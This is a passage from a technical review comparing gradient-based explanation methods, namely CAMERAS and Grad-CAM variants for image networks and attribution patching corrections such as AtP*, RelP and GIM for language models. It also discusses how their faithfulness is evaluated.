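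The evidence that the barycenter is more faithful than SmoothGrad is weak. In five-hour forecasts, where displacement is largest and the barycenter should help most, it scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. The measure records only whether a map beats random hiding at each percentage, not by how much, so it might miss a real difference.

WassersteinGrad took 14.6 seconds per map, compared with 7.4 for SmoothGrad and 0.4 for a single gradient. Essafouri and colleagues tested only one network, and they acknowledge that independent noise at each grid point is physically unrealistic because real wind varies smoothly. It is unclear how well their findings carry over to photographs. Weather maps have a fixed geography, so a displacement of 100 km matters, while a Grad-CAM grid of 7 by 7 positions leaves little room for small displacements.

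### Adding noise to Grad-CAM

Smooth Grad-CAM++ computes channel weights from noisy copies of the input. In *A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models*, Omeiza (2019) averages the first, second and third derivatives of the score at each position of a feature map over these copies and puts the averages into the Grad-CAM++ formula. (The published formula for $\alpha$ has the first derivative in its numerator where Grad-CAM++ has the second, presumably by mistake.) He compared maps for a few images with VGG-16 and found the Smooth Grad-CAM++ maps sharper, with more of the object highlighted, but reported no quantitative test.

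Expected Grad-CAM averages gradients using expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that expected gradients average over many baselines drawn from the training data and over points between each baseline and the input. This covers a much larger region than adding small noise to one image, and is meant to reduce saturation and dependence on any one baseline.

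Grad-CAM's raw-score weights at the last feature map of a ResNet are constant, so neither kind of average can change them. In VGG16 both kinds can change the weights, but Grad-CAM still averages over positions afterwards, which discards the same detail as before. If the two activations of the running example belong to one channel, noise of 0.1 on $a_2$ gives Grad-CAM weights of 1.65 before the switch and 1.85 after it, instead of 0.5 and 3. The noise doesn't change the displayed map, which is (1, 0.99) before the switch and (0.99, 1) after it.

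Averaging the position-wise weights over noise would keep the positions separate. In the example, the displayed map is then (0.44, 1) before the switch and (0.37, 1) after it, so it no longer jumps. But the second position has the higher value in both states, although it contributed nothing before the switch and 0.05 after it.

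## Can averaging over several image sizes keep the detail?

CAMERAS, proposed by Jalwana and colleagues, makes copies of an image by enlarging it, where SmoothGrad adds noise, and averages the gradients at each position over the copies. This is meant to steady the gradients without mixing positions the way Grad-CAM does, and to produce a grid finer than 7 by 7.

### How CAMERAS works

Jalwana and colleagues give the following procedure:

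1. Run the network on the image at its original size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and note the predicted class.
2. Enlarge the image in $N$ steps up to a maximum size. They use $N = 7$ and a maximum of about 1000 by 1000 pixels.
3. Run the network on each copy, and discard the copy if the predicted class has changed.
4. For each remaining copy, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the gradient at every position, and resize both to the size of the original image.
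5. Average the feature maps over the copies, and separately average the gradients.
6. Multiply the two averages position by position, sum over channels, apply a ReLU, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

If $T$ copies remain and $(t)$ marks the resized maps from copy $t$, the map before rescaling is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar G_k \odot \bar A_k\Big), \qquad \bar G_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t G_k^{(t)}, \qquad \bar A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t A_k^{(t)}.$$

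Enlarging an image adds no detail, because the extra pixels are interpolated. But the network produces a finer grid of values for a larger input. In a ResNet, a 1000-pixel copy gives a grid of about 32 by 32, so each value covers about 7 pixels of the original image in each direction instead of 32. Interpolation still supplies 98% of the values in the resized map.

Enlarging also changes what the filters respond to. At 1000 pixels an object is 4.5 times as wide as before, but the filters are the same size, so one that matched a whole ear may now cover only part of its edge. The larger grids therefore differ from the original feature map in content as well as resolution.

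The published rule for choosing the sizes seems to contain a mistake. It adds a larger increment at each step, which would take the seventh copy past 3,000 pixels. *The repository provides implementation of CAMERAS with PyTorch* (2021), the page that accompanies the code, uses the evenly spaced sizes 224, 324, 424 and 524 in its example.

In their supplement, Jalwana and colleagues report an average of 0.44 seconds per image for CAMERAS with a ResNet, compared with 0.07 for Grad-CAM. RISE, which measures how the score changes under thousands of masks, took 26.4 seconds. They also varied $N$ between 5 and 10 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The maps for different values of $N$ differed by 7% to 15% of their average norm, which the researchers consider reasonably stable. However, adding one step always changed the maps more than adding two. For example, going from 7 steps to 8 changed them by 11%,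 and going from 7 to 9 changed them by 7%. This suggests that the exact sizes matter, not just their number.

Discarding copies can also make the map unstable. If a small change to the image flips the predicted class at one size, that copy enters or leaves both averages at once.

### What the interpolation lemmas show

Jalwana and colleagues support their method, CAMERAS, with two lemmas about bilinear interpolation. The first is that enlarging a grid is more accurate the closer its original size is to its final size. From this they derive the second, that the resized map from a larger copy of the image is at least as accurate as the one from a smaller copy. They add a corollary that the average error over several maps is no greater than the error of the least accurate one. They conclude that CAMERAS is at least as accurate as the same calculation at the original image size.

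The first lemma is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't always true. For example, three evenly spaced samples, at both ends and the middle, reproduce a triangular peak exactly, while four evenly spaced samples miss its tip. The corollary holds for any set of numbers, since a mean can't exceed the maximum.

A more serious problem is that the lemmas measure every error against one ideal high-resolution map, although the network computes something different at each size. A map from the 1000-pixel copy may very accurately describe how the network handles that copy, but it may not be close to what the network computed for the original image, which the saliency map is supposed to explain.

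The lemmas also don't give a reason to average. If larger copies are always more accurate, the best choice is the largest copy alone, and mixing in the 7 by 7 grid only makes the result worse. Averaging could only be justified by reducing noise, but the lemmas don't limit how much a gradient changes when an activation changes, or show that such changes cancel across sizes.

### Averaging gradients and activations separately

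Whether the gradient errors cancel depends on how similarly the copies behave. In the head $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$, suppose $a_2$ rises past 1 at the original size while the hidden unit stays off at six other sizes. The averaged weight on $a_2$ then rises from 0 to only 0.71. If $a_2$ passes 1 at all seven sizes, the averaged weight rises from 0 to 5, just as it would without averaging. All the copies show the same picture, so they probably share some gradient errors, but Jalwana and colleagues don't measure how many.

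Averaging the gradients and activations separately can also introduce an error. One example uses the head $y = \max(0,\; 2a_1 + 3a_2 - 10)$ and two copies of an image.

| | Activations | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Enlarged copy | (0, 5) | (2, 3) | (0, 15) |
| CAMERAS | (2, 2.5) | (1, 1.5) | (2, 3.75) |

At the original size, the hidden unit is off. In the enlarged copy it is on, but the first activation is zero. The product for the first position is therefore zero in both copies. CAMERAS still displays that position at 53% of the maximum brightness, because it multiplies the activation from one copy by the gradient from the other. Averaging the two products instead would give $(0, 7.5)$ and leave the first position dark. CAMERAS thus discards the covariance between gradients and activations across image sizes, just as Grad-CAM discards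 it across positions.

### The pointing game

The paper's main test is the pointing game. Jalwana and colleagues ran the competing methods with TorchRay, a library that implements saliency methods and reproduces published benchmarks. Facebook's *Benchmarking*, the library's documentation, describes the rules. The method makes a saliency map for each class of object present in a photograph, and its answer is usually the map's brightest pixel. The answer is a hit if it lies within 15 pixels, about half the width of a ResNet grid cell, of an object of that class. For PASCAL VOC, any point inside the object's bounding box counts, even if it shows background.

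The scoring code in Facebook's *pointing game* module calculates a hit rate for each class and then averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It can also restrict the test to image-class pairs that the game's inventors marked as difficult.

The next table gives the scores in per cent on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, another collection of photographs with labelled objects. The baseline is always pointing at the centre of the image.

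| Network | Images | Centre | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VOC, all | 69.6 | 90.4 | 94.2 | +3.8 |
| | VOC, difficult | 42.4 | 82.3 | 88.8 | +6.5 |
| | COCO, all | 27.8 | 57.3 | 69.9 | +12.6 |
| | COCO, difficult | 19.5 | 52.3 | 66.4 | +14.1 |
| VGG16 | VOC, all | 69.6 | 86.6 | 86.2 | −0.4 |
| | VOC, difficult | 42.4 | 74.0 | 76.2 | +2.2 |
| | COCO, all | 27.8 | 54.2 | 55.4 | +1.2 |
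| | COCO, difficult | 19.5 | 49.0 | 50.7 | +1.7 |

The Grad-CAM scores match those in Facebook's documentation, so CAMERAS didn't benefit from an unusually weak baseline. With ResNet-50, CAMERAS beat every other method in the comparison. The "up to 27.5%" error reduction that Jalwana and colleagues claim appears to come from COCO, where CAMERAS had an error of 30.1%, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier method. With VGG16 on all VOC images, three other methods did better than CAMERAS.

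The game scores only a single point in each map, so a map that also covers a lot of background gets the same score as a precise one. This limit is well known, and Jalwana and colleagues themselves criticise it. A map can also score well for finding the object even if the network relied on something else.

The game tests every class in the photograph, whereas CAMERAS keeps only the copies for which the network's predicted class stays the same. The paper doesn't explain which copies count when, for example, the game tests the chair in a photograph of a dog on a chair and the network predicts the dog.

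### Where the ResNet gain comes from

Network quality doesn't seem to fully explain the larger gain with ResNet-50. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the gain to ResNet-50 being the better network, which they say permits better saliency maps. Grad-CAM should then benefit too, but on all COCO images it scores only 3.1 points higher with ResNet-50 than with VGG16, while CAMERAS scores 14.5 points higher.

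The formulas suggest a different explanation. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.benchmark.models* shows that the ResNet-50 in the pointing game ends in average pooling and one linear layer. With such a head, the gradient of the raw class score doesn't depend on the activations. If copy $t$ has $n_t$ positions in each feature map, the gradient is $u_k/n_t$ at all of them, and the average over copies is

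$$\bar G_k = u_k \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{n_t} = c\,u_k,$$

with the same constant $c$ for every channel. Before the final ReLU, the CAMERAS map is therefore

$$\sum_k c\,u_k \bar A_k = \frac{c}{T}\sum_t \Big[\sum_k u_k A_k^{(t)}\Big].$$

The bracket is the ordinary Class Activation Map (CAM) of copy $t$, resized to the original image. On a ResNet, CAMERAS is therefore an average of CAMs at several image sizes. Using one channel weight per feature map would give exactly the same picture, so the gain of 12.6 points must come from the activations of the enlarged copies, not from gradient detail that Grad-CAM had discarded. This is an inference from the formulas and the published code, and Jalwana and colleagues don't draw it.

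The inference doesn't depend much on which quantity they differentiated. It could also be the loss, rather than the raw score or the probability, because their algorithm writes the gradient with $\mathcal J$, which stands for the cross-entropy loss elsewhere in the paper. In all three cases, global pooling makes the gradient equal at every position of a feature map. With the probability or the loss, the channel weights could vary between image sizes, and averaging might steady them. Some of the gain could then come from better channel weights, but none from differences between positions.

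The choice of layer matters more. The argument applies to maps taken after the final ReLU, as in the ResNet-18 example, but not to the raw output of the last convolution, where gradients can differ between positions.

A finer grid is a plausible source of the gain, since Zhou and colleagues also saw localisation improve when they doubled GoogLeNet's grid. In percentage points, CAMERAS gained most on COCO and on the difficult subsets, which would fit this explanation if objects there are harder to locate on a coarse grid. But Grad-CAM made fewer errors on VOC to begin with, and CAMERAS removed a larger share of them (40%, against 30% on COCO). Enlarging small objects might also help the network recognise them, regardless of the grid. Running Grad-CAM once on a 1000-pixel copy of each image would show how much of the gain depends on averaging over sizes.

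### What VGG16 can tell

VGG16 tests the gradient claim more directly, because its head has hidden layers and its gradients can differ between positions. With VGG16, CAMERAS gained at most 2.2 points, and it lost 0.4 points on the full set of VOC images. If recovering gradient detail were a major advantage, the gains would probably be larger.

The test is not clean, though. The Grad-CAM example published with TorchRay takes VGG16's map at "features.29", the last ReLU before the final max pooling, where the grid is already 14 by 14. If the benchmark used this layer too, a finer grid had less room to improve VGG16's map than ResNet-50's. Unstable gradients may also have nearly cancelled the benefit of finer activations.

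The enlarged copies may not have provided finer gradients either. VGG16's first fully connected layer accepts only a 7 by 7 grid, and the standard version of the network averages larger grids down to that size. An 896-pixel copy, for instance, has a 28 by 28 grid after the final max pooling, so each value passed to the fully connected layer is the mean of a 4 by 4 block of positions. All 16 positions get the same gradient, so the gradients are still only as fine as a 7 by 7 grid, even though the activations are finer.

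Each of those 16 positions also gets only a sixteenth of the gradient, so the larger copies count for less in the average. If seven sizes are evenly spaced from 224 to 1000 pixels and the head is equally sensitive at each, the original image supplies about half of the averaged gradient. If the errors are independent and proportional to the gradients, averaging would shrink them by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.6 for seven copies that count equally.

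Facebook's code can also convert VGG16 to a fully convolutional version, which skips this averaging and applies the head to every 7 by 7 window of the larger grid. That version could provide finer gradients. Jalwana and colleagues don't say which version they used.

### Precision beyond one point

Because the pointing game ignores most of the map, Jalwana and colleagues also propose positive map density. They multiply the image by the saliency map, so that only the areas where the map is bright remain visible. They then divide the network's confidence in the correct class for this masked image by the map's mean brightness. A confidence of 0.8 with a mean brightness of 0.25 gives a density of 3.2. Negative map density uses the inverted map instead, and lower values of it are better.

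| Network | Positive density: Grad-CAM | CAMERAS | Negative density: Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2.33 | 3.20 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet | 2.35 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Inception | 2.18 | 3.15 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

CAMERAS does better in every case, and its maps probably cover less irrelevant background. But a map can also get a higher positive density just by being dark. A map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere only dims the photograph. If the network's confidence stays at 0.8, the map's positive density is 1.6, twice that of a map with a value of 1 everywhere.

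A photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" shows how a more precise map can be useful. Earlier methods that alter parts of the image had shown that Inception associated this label with the spoon rather than the sauce in the cup. CAMERAS showed the same thing without tuning for the particular image.

All of these networks end in global pooling and one linear layer, so for maps taken after the last ReLU, neither the densities nor the spoon can be evidence that position-wise gradients helped. Neither the paper nor its supplement tests the finer activations separately from the averaged gradients. One could test this by running CAMERAS on VGG16 with a single averaged weight per channel at each size and nothing else changed. If the scores stayed the same, the position-wise gradients would have added nothing measurable in the pointing game.

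## Do gradients mislead in the same way inside language models?

Researchers also use gradients to find which internal parts of a language model produced an output. They often check the gradient's prediction by replacing an activation and measuring the result, which makes errors easier to detect than in a saliency map. In many of the errors they report, the gradient gives an important component too little weight, which is the reverse of the error Jalwana and colleagues describe.

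### Activation patching and attribution patching

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a raw score for every possible next token. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to", it should give "Mary" a higher score than "John". This task is called indirect object identification, and the usual measure is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John".

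Activation patching tests how much one component affects this measure. A component can be a neuron or an attention head, one of several units in an attention layer that each move information between tokens. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and on a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "Sally" instead of the second "John". Save the activations.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace the component's activation with its value from the second prompt. The later layers then recompute their outputs.
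3. Take the change in the measure as the component's effect.

Every component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If $a$ and $a'$ are a component's activations on the two prompts and $M$ is the measure, the estimate is

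$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a.$$

This is gradient times activation with the second prompt as the baseline instead of zero. It is also the first term of a Taylor expansion, as Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *When Attribution Patching Lies*:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

If the gradient stays the same from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is exact. If it changes, the estimate can be wrong even in a smooth network whose gradients barely change when activations change slightly, because two prompts may produce very different activations. For the head $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$, the estimate can be too large or too small. As shown earlier, it is about 100 times too large when $a_2$ changes from 1.01 to 0. When $a_2$ changes from 0.5 to 2, the score rises by 5, but the estimate is zero.

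The error in a gradient estimate depends mainly on the layers above the component. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output. Across three model families, the path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

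### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights. When only one token's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends.

Suppose this token's weight is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and its score $x$ is 8 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.003, about 260 times too small. If the score starts on the steep part of the curve, the gradient can overestimate the change instead. When the score rises from 0 to 8, the weight rises by 0.50, but the gradient predicts a rise of 2.00, even though the weight can't exceed 1.

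Kramár and colleagues found many missed components of the first kind in the language model Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country a city is in. Most were queries and keys, the activations that determine the attention scores. To reduce these misses, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together, and it removed most of the misses among attention components.

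They focus on missed components partly because of how they use the method. They rank components by attribution patching, then check them with activation patching, starting at the top. An exaggerated estimate leads to one unnecessary check, but an important component ranked near the bottom may never be checked. They didn't measure how often the estimates were too high.

### Effects that cancel

A component can influence the output directly, through the network's shortcut connections, and indirectly, through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can be a large error relative to their total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect one by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it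 underestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.19, nearly twice the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this cancellation by computing one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops the cancellation. Their improved method, AtP*, combines this step with the recomputed softmax.

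In Pythia-12B, the procedure greatly improved the ranking of the worst-missed neurons. Direct and total effects were compared for three of these neurons. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total for one and 12.2 times for another, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The procedure helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, since a near-perfect cancellation on one prompt often doesn't recur on another.

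### Layer normalization

Before each attention or neuron layer, a transformer divides the residual stream, which is the running sum of earlier outputs, by its overall size. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that performs only this normalization. Suppose its activation is $(1, 0)$ on the first prompt and $(0, 1)$ on the second. Both have length 1, so replacing the first activation with the second changes the output from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The gradient at the first activation predicts $(1, 1)$. This prediction includes the new second value but leaves out the loss of the first, because slightly shrinking $(1, 0)$ doesn't change the normalized output.

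Treating the divisor as a constant gives the right answer here, but it can introduce an error in other cases. If the activation changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 0)$, the output stays at $(1, 0)$, as the ordinary gradient predicts, while the version with a constant divisor predicts $(0.9, 0)$. The analysis suggests that a constant divisor usually helps when the two activations are more than 60 degrees apart and often hurts when they are closer. It should therefore work better in experiments that replace the whole residual stream than in those that replace one neuron, though Kramár and colleagues left this for others to test.

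### Redundant attention

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe another way for gradients to vanish. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ the rate at which the output $z$ changes with that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

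If two tokens carry the same information and share all the attention, $g_j = g_k$ and the gradient is zero. Lowering one score only moves attention to the other token, so the head's output stays the same unless both scores are lowered.

Activation patching of either score also finds no effect, so the gradient is not a bad approximation in this case. Both methods correctly measure the effect of changing one score, but neither measures the effect of changing both. Edin and colleagues found such redundancy in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and data. They acknowledge that whether to measure the joint effect depends on the causal question.

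### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

Attention scores are products of queries and keys, and both depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input, so their product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180. The gradient is 120, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives an estimate of $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true effect.

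They correct this by halving the gradient wherever the network multiplies two such quantities. The correction is exact in their example because the replacement value is zero. If the input changes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the halved gradient predicts a fall of 60. Halving therefore makes the estimate worse for this smaller change.

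An estimate can also have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. When the instructions differed in direction, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other type of change, but the real effect was negative. Across all measured effects, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.089, not significantly different from zero. For other types of change, attribution patching was fairly accurate in early layers but increasingly understated the effects in later ones. If the error simply grew with the number of layers above a component, it would have been largest in the early layers instead.

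### Averaging along a path

For a single component, integrated gradients along the line from $a$ to $a'$ give the exact effect if one uses enough points. In the softmax example, the average slope between 8 and −2 is 0.088, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives the correct effect of −0.88. But each component needs its own series of backward passes. For models with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang put the time at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, with ten points per attention head.

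Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a path that takes less computation. They gradually blend the numerical representation of one prompt into that of the other, compute the gradients at five points, and multiply their average by the activation difference. One backward pass per point covers every connection in the model. However, everything in the network changes along this path, so the average no longer gives the exact effect of changing one connection. The intermediate inputs, such as the point halfway between "John" and "Sally", also don't correspond to any text.

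The path helps most when the gradient at the starting point is zero for every component. This happens when $M$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence is at its minimum of zero before patching, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching estimates every effect as zero. The path avoids this problem because the gradients at blended inputs are not zero.

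Hanna and colleagues tested their method by searching for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough for a task. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when all other connections carry activations from the second prompt. They searched for circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. The circuits they found with path averages were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. On some tasks, circuits based on activation patching were more faithful than both.

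Zhang and Wang instead add the second term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one extra backward pass per component. They can also divide the step from $a$ to $a'$ into several smaller steps and correct each one. The next table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of the true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. GIM is a method by Edin and colleagues that changes the backward pass.

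| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Path average, 10 points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly | 30.6 |
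| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly | 71.4 |

With five steps, the second-order correction makes the error small in only two of the five cases, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect object task. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error, and five steps bring it only somewhat below the error of attribution patching. In GPT-2, attribution patching understated the effect of one known head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

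The results for facts are puzzling because the path average and the second-order method should both reach the exact effect with enough steps, but in Gemma-2-2B both remain about 41% off. More points didn't help in Pythia-410M either, where the path average's error was about 18.5% with 35 points and 17.3% with ten. The gradient may change too abruptly for even 35 points to capture, or the path may not exactly match the replacement that activation patching makes. Gradient curvature alone doesn't seem to explain the remaining error.

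### Changing the backward pass

Path averages and second-order terms require extra passes. Other methods still use one backward pass but deliberately compute something other than the true gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, make three changes:

- They treat the divisor in layer normalization as a constant.
- At each neuron, they replace the slope of the activation function with its output divided by its input, the same ratio that DeepLIFT would use with a baseline of zero.
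- Where the network multiplies two signals in a gated layer, they give each half of the credit.

They correlated the estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task. Each cell in the next table gives the correlation for attribution patching and then for RelP. "Neuron layers" are the fully connected layers that alternate with attention.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Neuron layers |
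|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The estimates improve a lot where attribution patching was poor, but in Qwen2-7B they are still only a rough guide. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that are all twice too large could still have a correlation of 1. A few components with large effects can dominate the correlation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that attribution patching does especially badly in the first neuron layer of GPT-2 small.

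RelP also found circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those found by averaging gradients at ten points along a path, and it took much less computation.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) combines the constant divisor and the halving of products with a change to the softmax. During the backward pass, it computes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more equal. More tokens then enter the sum in the formula for redundant attention, and because their contributions differ, the gradient doesn't vanish. Edin and colleagues designed the softmax change to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

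On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits across several models and tasks, GIM had an average performance ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the path average of Hanna and colleagues and 0.93 for attribution patching. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of single components less accurately than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, GIM's error for single heads was three times that of attribution patching, although its circuits scored higher on the benchmark, at 2.24 compared with 1.20.

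These results are compatible because building a circuit removes many connections at once. Activation patching, which measures single effects exactly, can therefore also choose worse circuits than GIM. On a multiple-choice task with Qwen-2.5, activation patching scored 0.85 and GIM scored 2.47.

However, a performance ratio above 1 means that the circuit does better than the whole model, which can happen when it leaves out components that count against the correct answer. So a method can score well without reproducing the model's behaviour. On the benchmark's other measure, which compares the circuit's behaviour with the model's, GIM did about as well as the path average.

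### Averaging over prompts and tokens

Researchers usually want to know how a model performs a task in general, so they average effects over many prompts. If a head raises the measure by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others, its average effect is zero, although it matters on every prompt. Averaging absolute values gives 1 but hides the change of sign. Because opposite effects often cancel across prompts, Kramár and colleagues average absolute values when they estimate effects, but they define the true effect by the signed average. They would therefore rank this head highly, then reject it when they checked its true effect. They also saw components that responded only to one particular name, and averaging over many names makes such components look unimportant.

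Averaging removes errors only if they vary from prompt to prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching tends to make the same kind of error for a given component on different prompts of a task. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Averaging over more prompts therefore helps little, just as averaging across a feature map helps little when its errors are correlated.

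Recurring errors are easier to correct, though. Zhang and colleagues measured the true effects on some prompts, calculated each component's average error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. For attention heads in Qwen models, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task. They expect the method to save as much computation as the exact measurements require within a few thousand prompts.

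Errors on a single prompt also tend to have the same sign across components. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues used some of their exact measurements to estimate this shared error and added it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. This left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the activation difference separately at each token, as HiResCAM does at each position in an image. It doesn't average gradients over tokens, which would be the closest equivalent of Grad-CAM's averaging over an image. Kramár and colleagues also keep each token's result separate, so the same head counts as a different component at each token. Hanna and colleagues give each connection one score for the whole prompt, which doesn't show at which tokens the connection matters. A connection that adds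 2 at "Mary" and subtracts 2 at "John" gets a score of zero.

For subject-verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues average over sentences but keep token positions separate. This works because their sentences follow templates in which each position always has the same role. In ordinary text, the fifth token may be a subject in one sentence and a verb in the next, so averaging by position would mix their effects.

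## How can one tell a more accurate map from a smoother one?

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained network relied on, so researchers can't compare a saliency map with the right answer. They use indirect measures, and the choice of measure often determines whether raw or averaged gradients look better. Averaging tends to make maps steadier and helps them cover the whole object, but neither property shows that a map describes the network correctly.

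### Overlap with the object

Localization measures such as IoU compare the highlighted region with a person's outline of the object. This comparison suits methods for finding objects, but using it to test an explanation assumes that the network relied on the whole object.

Draelos and Carin mention networks for which this is false. One recognised horses by a copyright watermark, and another predicted pneumonia from metal tokens. A faithful map of the horse network would highlight the watermark and get an IoU of zero, while a map that wrongly highlighted the horse would score well and hide the fault. They also show a photograph where Grad-CAM made it seem that the network had predicted "potted plant" from the plant alone, but the position-wise map showed that it had also used other parts of the image.

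An accurate map can have a low IoU even when the network uses the object. If a network recognises a dog by its head, and the head fills a quarter of the dog's outline, a map that highlights only the head has an IoU of 25%. Highlighting the whole dog would raise the IoU to 100%. Grad-CAM's small lead over HiResCAM in IoU is therefore weak evidence about which map is right. Overlap is more informative when the experimenter controls which parts of the image the network can use, as with the VGG16 version that could not use the bottom.

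### Stability

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability by the largest change in a map $\Phi$ when the input $x$ moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

They call this max-sensitivity, and lower is more stable. A map that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, however uninformative it is.

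Averaging over positions can get a perfect score in nearly the same way. Yeh and colleagues scale every map to length 1 before scoring it. In the two-position head $y = a_1 + 5\max(0, a_2 - 1)$, the raw gradient then has a max-sensitivity of 1.27 when $a_2$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01. The averaged gradient has a max-sensitivity of zero, because its two weights are always equal and scaling removes the change in their size.

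There is also more than one kind of stability. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps steadier under input noise but less steady relative to changes in the class scores.

### Removing parts of the image

Nielsen and colleagues say an explanation has high fidelity if it gives high values to features whose removal greatly reduces the network's performance. The deletion and insertion tests apply this idea to pixels.

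Both tests, like Score-CAM's masking, run the network on images unlike its training data. A grey patch over a dog's face removes the face but also adds four straight edges, and either change could lower the score. Mehrpanah and colleagues note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the result also depends on what replaces the pixels and on the order of removal.

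A map's smoothness can affect its score on a deletion test. Yeh and colleagues observe that removing scattered pixels takes away little information, because the surrounding pixels reveal what was there. Deleting a compact blob removes a whole region, so a map of scattered points may therefore do worse even if the points are the right ones. The bias can also go the other way, since scattered blank pixels act as noise that may confuse the network.

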